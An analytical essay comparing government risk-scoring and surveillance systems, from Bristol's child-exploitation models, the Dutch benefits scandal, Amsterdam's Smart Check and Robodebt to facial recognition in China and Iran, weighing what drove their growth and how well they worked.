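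The council also had a financial reason to act. Insight Bristol (2019), the team of council and police analysts that built the system, explained in an application for a policing award that the project grew out of the national Troubled Families programme, which paid councils for helping vulnerable families early. The team's head, former police officer Gary Davies, reasoned that a school might know about a child's absences and the police about violence at home, but neither fact alone would bring in social services. The government later gave much the same reason for the duty to share information in section 4 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act.

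The Think Family Database opened in 2016. It has records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). IICSA, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse, counted 35 datasets in it. The team did not ask residents for consent, because the law lets public bodies share data to protect children. In March 2016, the police force's ethics committee advised that the public must know about the force's predictive work, but for years few residents had heard of the database.

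The team then built a model to find children at risk of sexual exploitation:

1. It took a group of children whom the charity Barnardo's was already helping because of exploitation, and wound their records back to the day the help began, since the help itself would have lowered their risk.
2. It compared other children with this group on more than 90 indicators, including absence from school, homelessness and domestic abuse, for both the child and the family.
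3. It looked for risky associates. The model treated two people as linked if at least three recorded events, such as crimes or missing-person reports, involved them both.
4. It gave each child the higher of two scores, one from the statistical comparison and one from a list of risk factors that police analysts had drawn up.

The team tested the model on the same group of children it had learned from. The model found 94% of them, and they made up 69% of everyone it flagged. The team counted the other 31% as children whose risk nobody had noticed. Some may have been, but the application describes no check that could distinguish them from false positives. The team also reported that the scores and other tools helped send 243 cases to key workers in 2017–18. That figure measures the agencies' activity and doesn't show whether the children became safer.

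### Wider coverage and worse scores

The team soon used its work to rank schools by their pupils' level of risk as well, and the council used the ranking to decide where to send social care staff. By 2019 the team was considering using the ranking to place police community support officers too, although the models were meant to identify children who needed protection. Elle Pearson, a researcher who interviewed more than a dozen police and council staff, told Wilding and Burgess that she had seen function creep as the systems took in more data and were used beyond their original purposes.

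Avon and Somerset Police also created at least 23 models of its own to predict, among other things, who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. The force's *Data science* reports a higher count of 40 to 50 models deployed since 2013, including some that forecast demand for officers. An app for managing offenders was designed to cover around 300,000 people.

The child exploitation models got worse as the police extended them to a larger area. By 2019, the team had retrained the sexual exploitation model on the smaller set of indicators that Bristol shared with neighbouring Somerset. The police then wanted to score children across all five council areas the force covers. They could not get the other councils to agree to share data, so they stopped using Bristol's data and relied on their own. Police records cover victims and suspects but leave out most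 of the school, housing and welfare information the model had used.

After the change, Bristol's social workers noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the lists and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. One worker used to check all 30 names on the list and email colleagues about them, but gave up because it took too long. The police may well have had a good motive for extending the model beyond Bristol, since children elsewhere also needed protection. But once the data-sharing talks had stalled, they chose a worse model for the whole region over keeping a better one for Bristol alone.

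Loss of data is a less certain explanation for the failure of the second model, which scored children's risk of criminal exploitation. Wilding and Burgess describe it as drawing on data from many agencies. But Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* says the score only added up risk factors from police records, because nobody had a clear group of exploited children to train a model on. If the score only ever used police records, losing council data can't have caused it to fail.

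The council stopped using both models in May 2023, according to its disclosure to The Bristol Cable (*Surveillance isn't safeguarding*, 2026). Around the same time, the non-profit Social Finance completed a review for the Bristol and Somerset councils. Its reviewers found the database useful to child protection staff but called the risk scores its "weakest element". They could not test the models because nobody could find the source code. Neither the council nor the police seem to have kept a record of why they stopped using the scores.

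### The audit and the replies

The police gave WIRED more than 36,000 performance figures for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024, and WIRED passed them to the auditing firm Eticas. Most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people the burglary model flagged were real cases. Eticas also found that the performance of several models fluctuated in ways "not typical of well-governed models".

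The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that the years of audit figures came from an automated process that had kept running on an old file. It said that a police expert reviews each model before use and that the force updates or turns off any that perform badly. Its website describes an ethics group that reviews every project, but a spokesperson told WIRED that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The force is now looking for an independent reviewer.

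The model in the offender management app did better in the latest figures, from July 2025. About three in four of the people it flagged went on to offend, but it flagged only one in three of those who offended. If 300 people in the app offended, the model would have flagged 100 of them and about 33 people who did not. Predictions of rare events are usually much less precise than this. The precision is probably higher here because the app scores people with recent links to an offence, who often reoffend. The police could also have raised the figure by paying extra attention to flagged people and so recording more of their offences.

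Davies, who has since retired, believes that the database helped protect children by giving staff a fuller picture more quickly. The Social Finance reviewers partly agreed, since they thought the database could "lead to timelier responses". The Bristol Cable's *Police and council defend safeguarding app* also reports the council's claim that the schools' version helped protect hundreds of children. Nobody has published a comparison with similar children elsewhere, so the claim is plausible but untested.

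Davies also thinks the scores did little harm, because staff neither understood nor valued them. But in 2019 his team said the scores had played "a key role" in directing help to the 243 cases. If staff ignored the scores, then the scores can't have done much to protect children, and any benefit must have come from having the records in one place. If staff did use them, some families may have faced suspicion because of a bad score, and without records nobody can find out which families.

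The database is still running, and the council still uses a model that predicts which children will end up out of education and work. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) has announced live facial recognition, with a first use planned in Bath on 25 November. The system compares passers-by with a watchlist and deletes the faces that don't match. It is not an extension of the database, but the force chose to adopt new surveillance technology even though its models had failed.

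### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can receive a childcare allowance, which the tax office pays in advance and may later claim back. In 2012, the tax office received extra money to fight fraud on condition that the fraud it uncovered would cover the cost. The government also cut the budgets of the ministries responsible for the benefits to pay for the extra checks. Dutch budgeting normally requires investments to earn their money back, but here that meant the state was relying on money from the checks before anyone knew how much fraud there was.

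The next year, the tax office introduced what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it, as Dutch News reported in *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

A high score would have mattered much less if the penalties had been mild. The tax office could make parents repay every euro they had received, sometimes because of the smallest mistake, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €100 of it might owe the full €10,000. The tax office treated parents this way from 2004 to 2019 but only began using the model in 2013, so the model cannot have caused the earlier cases.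 It probably affected which parents suffered under a harsh rule that already existed.

Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers took more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal, although this does not show how many would otherwise have stayed at home. The scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into the scandal's causes, concluded in 2024 that the authorities had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

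The number of victims is still in dispute. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on the compensation scheme. Each recognised victim gets at least €30,000. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources believe that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims, which would leave at most about 24,000 who were.

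Those roughly 20,000 people had qualified because the tax office supposedly stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. Officials warned from the start that the office's records showed it had sent letters to many of them, but the politicians in charge blocked the use of those records. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, and said nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

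If NRC's sources are right, the government's decisions were distorted twice because one kind of mistake drew more blame than the other. Before the scandal, the tax office had more to fear from missing a fraudster than from ruining an innocent parent. Afterwards, ministers' greatest fear was treating an innocent parent unfairly again, so they paid people whose claims their own files did not support. The compensation budget is now approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

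### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch cities also used scores to find fraud among people on welfare. Rotterdam's algorithm ranked recipients partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, though neither is evidence of fraud. Reporters who tested the system found it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city suspended it.

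Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find more errors among those it did. Until 2007 it had visited every applicant at home, and more than half of its recent investigations of applicants had found nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

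The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and defined fairness as an equal chance of wrongful investigation for people from different groups. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council got the city to drop some of the characteristics but still opposed the project, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

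In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as applicants with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The model had no data on nationality or gender, so it must have relied on characteristics correlated with them.

To correct the bias, the city's analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 applications from people with non-Western nationalities, and in 40 of 100 from people with Western ones. If each of the 60 applications with errors counts as two-thirds of a case, and each of the 40 as one and a half, errors make up half of the weighted cases in both groups. A model trained on the weighted cases is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

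The correction seemed to work. In the next tests, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The digital rights campaigner Hans de Zwart warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women from migrant families, even if it treated migrants as a whole fairly.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the applications that needed checking. It was biased again, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Reporters found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

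It isn't clear why the bias changed direction. One possible reason is that the model was trained only on people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot used it to score people nobody had singled out. A correction that balances results for the first group may not balance them for the second.

The city official in charge stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, and the whole project ended in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports. The official later said that a system with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. Cost alone doesn't explain the decision, since Smart Check had cost roughly €535,000, much less than the city hoped to save in a single year.

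The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, but applicants did not necessarily get fairer treatment as a result. The city had also tested the caseworkers and found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked the income people reported against tax records, rather than predicting anything. People on benefits told the government what they earned each fortnight, and the tax office had their income for the whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used software that divided the yearly income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports.

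This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student has no income and lives on benefits for 13 fortnights, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. That is A$26,000 for the year, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that the student had an unreported income of A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The department asked people to explain such differences, sometimes years later, and those who could not find their old payslips could end up with a debt they did not owe.

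The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averages. The proposal that went to ministers the next year nevertheless indicated that no new law was needed. The government put the scheme in its 2015 budget and counted on it to save more than A$1 billion. Those savings depended on averaging, because checking people's real fortnightly pay would have taken far more staff. Anyone who later questioned the method was therefore also questioning savings that were already in the budget.

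The department went from examining about 20,000 mismatches a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. Tribunal members ruled against averaging in several cases in 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method for everyone else. It stopped using the method only in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

In 2021, another judge approved a settlement for the victims and found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of it. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves while facing these debts. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme also lost the government more than half a billion dollars after refunds and other costs.

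### Geolitica in Plainfield

Police in Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, bought the patrol software PredPol, later called Geolitica. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, published by The Markup in 2023, examined 23,631 of the software's predictions from February to December 2018. Each prediction was for a type of crime in a particular place during a police shift of about 11 hours. Fewer than 100, or less than 1 in 200, matched a later report of that type of crime. For burglary, the rate was about 1 in 1,000.

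The reporters left out the 129 places that officers had visited during the shift, because their presence might have prevented a crime there. They could count only reported crimes. Americans report fewer than half of violent and property crimes, so the true success rate may have been higher.

Even perfect software would have scored fairly low on this measure. The actual software made about 80 predictions a day, and the city never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so at most about 28% of the predictions could have matched one. The Markup also did not have another forecast for comparison. In the Kent trial, the same company's method correctly predicted more crimes than a police analyst did, and a low success rate in Plainfield is compatible with that result. But the low rate means that an officer who followed the software would almost always have arrived at a place with no crime of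 the predicted type.

A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that the department had seldom used the software, "if at all", and had dropped it. The first year had cost $20,500, which the captain thought might have been better spent on mentoring young people. The company that sold it closed at the end of 2023. These results concern software from 2018 and are a poor guide to what police forces can buy now.

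### What drove growth and what stopped it

| Case | What the agency wanted | Who bore the errors | What grew | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | To find exploited children early | Children the scores missed and families they wrongly flagged | The area covered, the uses and the number of models | Staff distrust and an outside review; the database continues |
| Dutch childcare benefits | To recover money lost to fraud | Parents, many from migrant families | Demands for repayment | The press and parliament |
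| Rotterdam | To find welfare fraud | Women, parents and people with poor Dutch | Not known | Outside criticism |
| Amsterdam | Fewer investigations that found more errors | Women, Dutch nationals and parents | The number of people flagged, during the pilot only | The city's own test |
| Robodebt | Budget savings | People on benefits | Checks, from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week | A court case |
| Plainfield | Less crime | Hardly anyone, since officers ignored it | Nothing | Lack of interest |

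Errors did the most damage where the government expected to make money from the decisions. Wrongly accused parents in the Netherlands and students in Australia often paid, so false positives brought in revenue, at least until a court or parliament intervened. An agency that loses nothing from a false positive does best by pursuing everyone it can, however weak the suspicion. Amsterdam, by contrast, wanted to flag fewer people, so it counted a rise in flags as a failure and had a reason to stop.

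More advanced technology did not lead to more harm. Robodebt used division and affected hundreds of thousands of people, while Smart Check used machine learning and reached about 1,600 applications. In Australia, the software removed a practical limit because the department no longer needed an employee to examine each mismatch. AI could remove the same limit for decisions that require someone to read a file.

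In most of these cases, the agency came to deal with more people. There is less evidence of systems being used for new purposes. The clearest example is Bristol's plan to use school rankings to decide where to place police support officers. None of the six cases involves a ruler or party using a system against opponents, and in the Netherlands the government resigned over the scandal.

The reports also provide little evidence on whether people start to behave alike. The most relevant case is a Danish algorithm called Really Single, which Amnesty International's researchers describe in GIJN's *How We Did It*. It looks for people who falsely claim benefits for living alone, and it treats "unusual" living arrangements as a sign of fraud. These arrangements could include a household with three generations or more than two children. Such a family could attract less suspicion by living more conventionally,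 but nobody has measured whether any family has done so. The Danish authorities dispute parts of the research.

### The cases nobody reports

Reporters look for scandals, so published cases are a poor guide to how often agencies expand their use of surveillance. Suppose 100 agencies buy a risk-scoring tool and 10 of them misuse or overextend it. If journalists report on 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the other 90, two-thirds of the published cases will involve misuse or overextension, although the true rate is one in ten.

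Quiet closures are easy to miss. Many of the American counties in Eiermann's study dropped their child protection scores, often because they saw little benefit, and Kent Police cancelled its contract with PredPol because the force struggled to show that the software reduced crime. Research may also over-represent dramatic closures. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision to stop using a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below". When a department loses interest in a system, as Plainfield's did, the closure hardly fits that definition.

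Successes get publicity too, but mainly from the agencies themselves and often before anyone has checked them. While Bristol's sexual exploitation model was in use, OECD OPSI, which collects examples of government innovation, featured it as a tool that was helping hundreds of vulnerable young people. Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield police sergeant who loved the department's "successes" with the software, but his captain said the department seldom used it.

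Some harmful systems may never be discovered. Denmark's benefits agency refused to let Amnesty audit its algorithms, saying that the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit the details. It also overwrites its records of which cases were high-risk, so nobody can count the errors by group. Amnesty did report a figure for another of the agency's algorithms, which is used to find people who have secretly moved abroad. It said that 90% of the cases this algorithm opened turned out not to involve fraud (covered by Fortune, 2024).

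Two of the six cases are less affected by this selection, because the reporters got involved before they knew how the cases would turn out. Amsterdam opened its files to Lighthouse Reports in 2023, when it still expected Smart Check to succeed. The Markup studied Plainfield because it was the only one of 38 police departments to provide more than a day's worth of data on where its officers had patrolled. Neither agency ended up with more control than before. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often agencies gain control, and a city willing to share its files may be unusually careful. Researchers could get a better estimate by following every system on a public list, such as the Dutch register where Amsterdam had listed Smart Check, including systems that drew no complaints.

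## Evidence from authoritarian states

An interior ministry told to prevent unrest is also a harm-reducing agency, but the ruling party decides what counts as harm. The best evidence comes from China, where protests lead local police to buy facial recognition, and the purchases seem to reduce later unrest. Iran's experience suggests that surveillance is much less effective against a mass uprising.

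### Officials judged on stability

*The Rise of the Chinese Security State* (Wang and Minzner, 2015) traces China's security state to the early 1990s, after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe had alarmed the country's leaders. The Communist Party raised the rank of police chiefs and gave local unrest more weight when evaluating officials. Under the "one-vote veto" rule, a serious failure to keep order could disqualify an official from promotion, regardless of other achievements.

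The targets were often numerical. CECC's *Communist Party, State Council Order Stronger Controls Over Society* describes an order that set 2006 as the date for reducing "mass incidents", which included strikes, marches and collective petitions. In 2013 the party secretary of Hefei proposed ranking the city's districts each month by their number of irregular and mass petitions, according to a newspaper article translated by the human rights group Dui Hua.

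The pressure reaches the people who watch individual neighbourhoods, many of whom are "grid workers", each responsible for a small block of households. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) found through interviews that many neighbourhoods score these workers out of ten each month and reduce their pay when they lose points. A worker loses one point for failing to visit someone on a watchlist, but two to five for failing to settle a complaint before it becomes collective action.

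The number of protests is a proxy for discontent, and an official can lower that number by solving the problem, paying people off, arresting the organisers or hiding the incident. Wang and Minzner found that local governments used concessions as well as repression. They also cite surveys from the late 1980s that found many police officers with high quotas for solving crimes left crimes unreported. The mandate therefore doesn't make surveillance inevitable, but an official who learns early who is angry can offer concessions or make arrests before a protest is counted against any official.

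The same system also responds to harms that any government would want to prevent. In November 2024 a man drove into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai and killed at least 35 of them, apparently because he was unhappy with his divorce settlement. According to *Going Xianzhong Mode* (Thornton, 2025), President Xi Jinping then told local governments to control risks at their source, and Zhuhai began screening for people with "four no's and five losses". The four no's were no spouse, no child, no steady income and no assets, and the losses included failed investments and mental disorders. One office in Suzhou sent out 3,800 people, registered 81,000 residents and identified 83 with "five losses", 48 of them because of failed investments.

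If all of China flagged people at that rate, the list would have about 1.4 million names. Thornton cites a count of 17 mass murders in 2024. Even if every attacker had been on such a list, fewer than one in 80,000 of the people on it would have committed a mass murder that year.

Local Chinese officials had long kept track of residents in financial or emotional trouble. Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post that the purpose shifted from supporting these people to spotting those who might attack the public. BNN Bloomberg's *China's Lone Wolf Attacks Pose Challenge for Xi's Security State* (2024) reports that a senior party official responsible for law enforcement also urged colleagues to search legal records for people who posed a risk. Because the aim was to prevent massacres, this shift resembles the drift a children's department might undergo. But the grid workers who screen residents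 also lose points when residents protest.

### Unrest and police purchases

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed statistical evidence in *AI-tocracy* (not the study of censorship software with the same title by Cao, Li and Yue). They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from the news, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by any of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition AI companies, and found 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security agencies. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

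Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture (the level of government below the province) with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, facial-recognition contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, which suggests the police were reacting to the unrest.

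A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest that depended on the weather. They used 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind, and recorded whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. A thunderstorm on a day of protests elsewhere can change whether people gather in one city, but it is unlikely to be related to that city's police budget. If technology purchases still follow the unrest that the weather predicts, the unrest is probably causing them.

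On this measure the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. This is good evidence that unrest leads to purchases, but the true effect may be closer to the simple estimate of 0.20. Weather could also affect purchases in other ways, for instance if a flooded city bought cameras to monitor its roads, but weather predicted purchases only when there was also unrest elsewhere.

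Besides software, the police bought high-resolution cameras, and these purchases rose by about 0.43 standard deviations after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

Fewer recruits did not necessarily mean a smaller security apparatus. Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the new systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu theorises that a dictator who can identify opponents has less need to buy off the whole population. The randomised trials of risk scores could not have detected such increases in security spending and arrests.

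### Whether the purchases worked

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already bought facial recognition. They used weather because places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. In general, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, this effect was about a quarter smaller. The estimate is imprecise, and with all the study's controls the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 54%.

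Several checks support the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run cities buying more technology. Earlier unrest did not weaken the effect of the weather, and the estimate hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for police hiring. But the AI was not assigned at random, so a city that bought it may also have become stricter in ways that the contracts do not record.

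The result is about surges in unrest more than its usual level. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others. Prefectures with more of both AI and cameras showed a larger reduction in the weather's effect, by more than half, but had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest in average weather. This may be only because troubled places buy more equipment. Still, the study is better evidence that facial recognition stops some protests from breaking out at tense moments than that it makes a city calmer all year.

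Later research partly supports this. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) used 8.2 million street-view images to locate cameras and compared them with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable citywide effect. In the most heavily monitored spots, cameras reduced protests within 200 metres, but some protests may have moved a few hundred metres away. Beraja and colleagues had also found that cameras without facial recognition, which cannot automatically identify organisers, did not reduce unrest.

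Once surveillance has identified someone, a person still has to act on that information. Guo found that more neighbourhood workers made complaints less likely to turn into unrest, while more cameras did not. Using 51,611 contracts, the sociologist Han Zhang's team found fewer protests in cities that digitally monitored these grid workers, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). The workers carry location-tracking phones and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Some of the effect of digital surveillance may therefore come from making the state's own staff work harder.

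Surveillance's effect on public compliance may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two surveillance pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. They found that new surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, but the effect shrank as people got used to it and reconsidered how likely they were to be punished. A study that covers only the first year or two could overstate how much control a ruler gains.

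### The companies that won the contracts

Beraja and colleagues also asked whether repression helps the AI industry. They counted a contract as politically motivated if a public security agency signed it after a quarter in which the agency's prefecture had above-median unrest. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers.

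Any government contract might help a company, so they also compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a hospital, school or similar body in a place with similar levels of unrest. The companies with security contracts produced about 10 more products than the others. When they adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap fell to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap remained significant in a version that used the weather to predict unrest. Some of the advantage may therefore come from larger contracts, and some from access to police data, which companies can use to train other products.

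The number of products is a weak measure of their quality, and Beraja and colleagues accept that most were small improvements. Companies with politically motivated contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. These imports coincide with a wider decline in the importing countries' institutions, but they may not cause it, because a government that is already dismantling its courts may buy surveillance as part of the same effort.

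### What the contracts leave out

A contract proves that the police bought something, but researchers have to infer their motive from the timing, and the same equipment has ordinary uses. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks. A police chief could sincerely want cameras to catch thieves and also gain a tool against protesters. Beraja and colleagues also identified purchases by who sold the equipment, so some orders from companies that make other products may have had little to do with facial recognition.

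The measure of unrest relies on the news, and the Chinese state controls most of the country's news. If police who buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest will seem to fall more than it does. This bias is less likely because Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers of events in other sources, including Radio Free Asia, and similar results for protests and for less sensitive events. However, the paper's event counts are inconsistent. Its summary table gives an average of 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter, which adds up to nearly 20,000, about twice the 9,267 in the text.

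Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data end before large language models came into wide use, and their main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. Such contracts made up almost 40% of the public security contracts for AI in Xinjiang, the region with the harshest surveillance.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang's police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compare. The government said its aim in the region was to prevent terrorism, after attacks in 2013 and 2014 that killed dozens of civilians. Most of the people it targeted were Uyghurs and other Muslims.

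For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The platform combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones with details that officials typed in, including a person's blood type and height. It could flag people for many lawful habits, such as using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, seldom talking to neighbours or having one of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Officials then received instructions through the app to investigate and report back. Much of this seems to have relied on simple rules rather than sophisticated prediction.

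In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked government bulletin as part of the *China Cables*. According to the bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", their term for internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. China's government called the leaked documents fabricated and described the camps as vocational training centres.

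Neither source shows how many of the people flagged had planned violence, but when an ordinary habit such as using the back door counts as a warning sign, nearly all of them are likely to be harmless. Such a low threshold is consistent with an agency that bears almost none of the harm from flagging harmless people. The platform also gives people a strong reason to live like everyone else, since that is safest.

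### Health codes and the end of zero-covid

China's covid health codes affected nearly everyone in the country. Each person's code had a colour that was meant to reflect their risk of infection, judged from things like travel, contacts and test results, and a red code could mean quarantine. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people often got a red code with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal.

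In June 2022, officials in Henan used red codes against the bank depositors. The disciplinary commission of Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, later found that 1,317 depositors had received them and punished five officials. The officials had needed no new technology, and they didn't have to predict anything because they already knew who the depositors were. The punishments suggest that the party regarded this use as an abuse once it became a national scandal, but the party's own disciplinary body handled the case, not an independent court.

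That October, a protester hung banners attacking the government from a bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns without writing anything that censors could forbid. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its covid controls. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which rulers tighten controls until people push back, then abruptly loosen them. They see it as a consequence of the calibration dilemma. The historical evidence for the cycle is mainly this one episode. The protests probably mattered, but the economy was also under strain, and officials were saying that the latest variant of the virus had weakened. Anastasopoulos and Lian also acknowledge that the government became stricter with protesters at the same time as it loosened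 its disease rules.

The episode is better evidence that people unite against controls that affect them all. Xinjiang's platform probably produced many false positives too, but they fell mostly on minorities whom the rest of the country seldom heard from. Detaining thousands of people there in a week did not lead to a reversal like the one in December 2022. False positives weaken a ruler when the people they harm can make trouble, and a ruler can avoid much of that trouble by choosing whom to watch most closely.

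### Language models and censorship

Private companies do much of China's online censorship. Ong's *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* explains that these companies detect sensitive words, suppress troublesome posts and let some discussion continue, with a precision the state lacks on its own. People can fairly easily evade a filter that looks for words by using a nickname or a blank sheet of paper. A language model can recognise a complaint about a corrupt official even if the complaint contains no forbidden word.

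In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently built to help a language model find sensitive posts. The topics included pollution, food safety, financial fraud, labour disputes and political satire. Many of these are grievances that lead to local protests, so such a system could warn officials of protests early as well as remove posts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests against China in Western countries. The users said the tool sent its findings to Chinese authorities.

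These reports show that people are building such tools, but not how accurate they are or whether they prevent protests. Since 2022, the Chinese government has required large platforms to file details of their algorithms in a national register if those algorithms can affect public opinion. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, later rules for generative AI require people to review politically sensitive functions. Those reviewers will be slower than the software, so the state is giving up some speed to keep control of what it censors.

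### Iran's cameras and the 2026 uprising

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public. After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the authorities installed street cameras that used AI to find women who did not comply. In 2025, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran described an app that let the police and approved members of the public report the licence plate of a car carrying a woman with uncovered hair. The owner could then receive a text message threatening to impound the car.

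Detecting an uncovered head is much easier than predicting who will join a revolt, yet many women kept defying the rule. The reason may be a lack of punishment more than a lack of information. Suppose the police can punish 1,000 women a day. If 2,000 break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment that day, but if a million do, the chance is 0.1%, even if cameras identify every one of them. Similarly, one guard in the panopticon could deter every prisoner only because the prisoners did not all break the rules together.

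In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since the 1979 revolution, and write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government survived by firing live ammunition and bringing in foreign militias. The uprising shows that a state with widespread AI cameras can still face a revolt. It is weaker evidence about surveillance in general, because Iran set up the cameras to enforce a dress code and lacks China's dense network of grid workers and police databases. Uprisings that surveillance does prevent are also missing from the historical record.

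### Fewer protests and larger revolts

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI can entrench an autocratic government, while Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it leaves rulers exposed to error. Much of the evidence for the two views comes from different situations. Facial recognition is well suited to finding a known person. Moscow's metro cameras, for example, helped the police find Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-man demonstration in 2019. Police can use it in the same way to remove the few organisers a small protest depends on. It helps much less when a shared grievance, such as a lockdown, brings out people who have never protested before and need no organiser.

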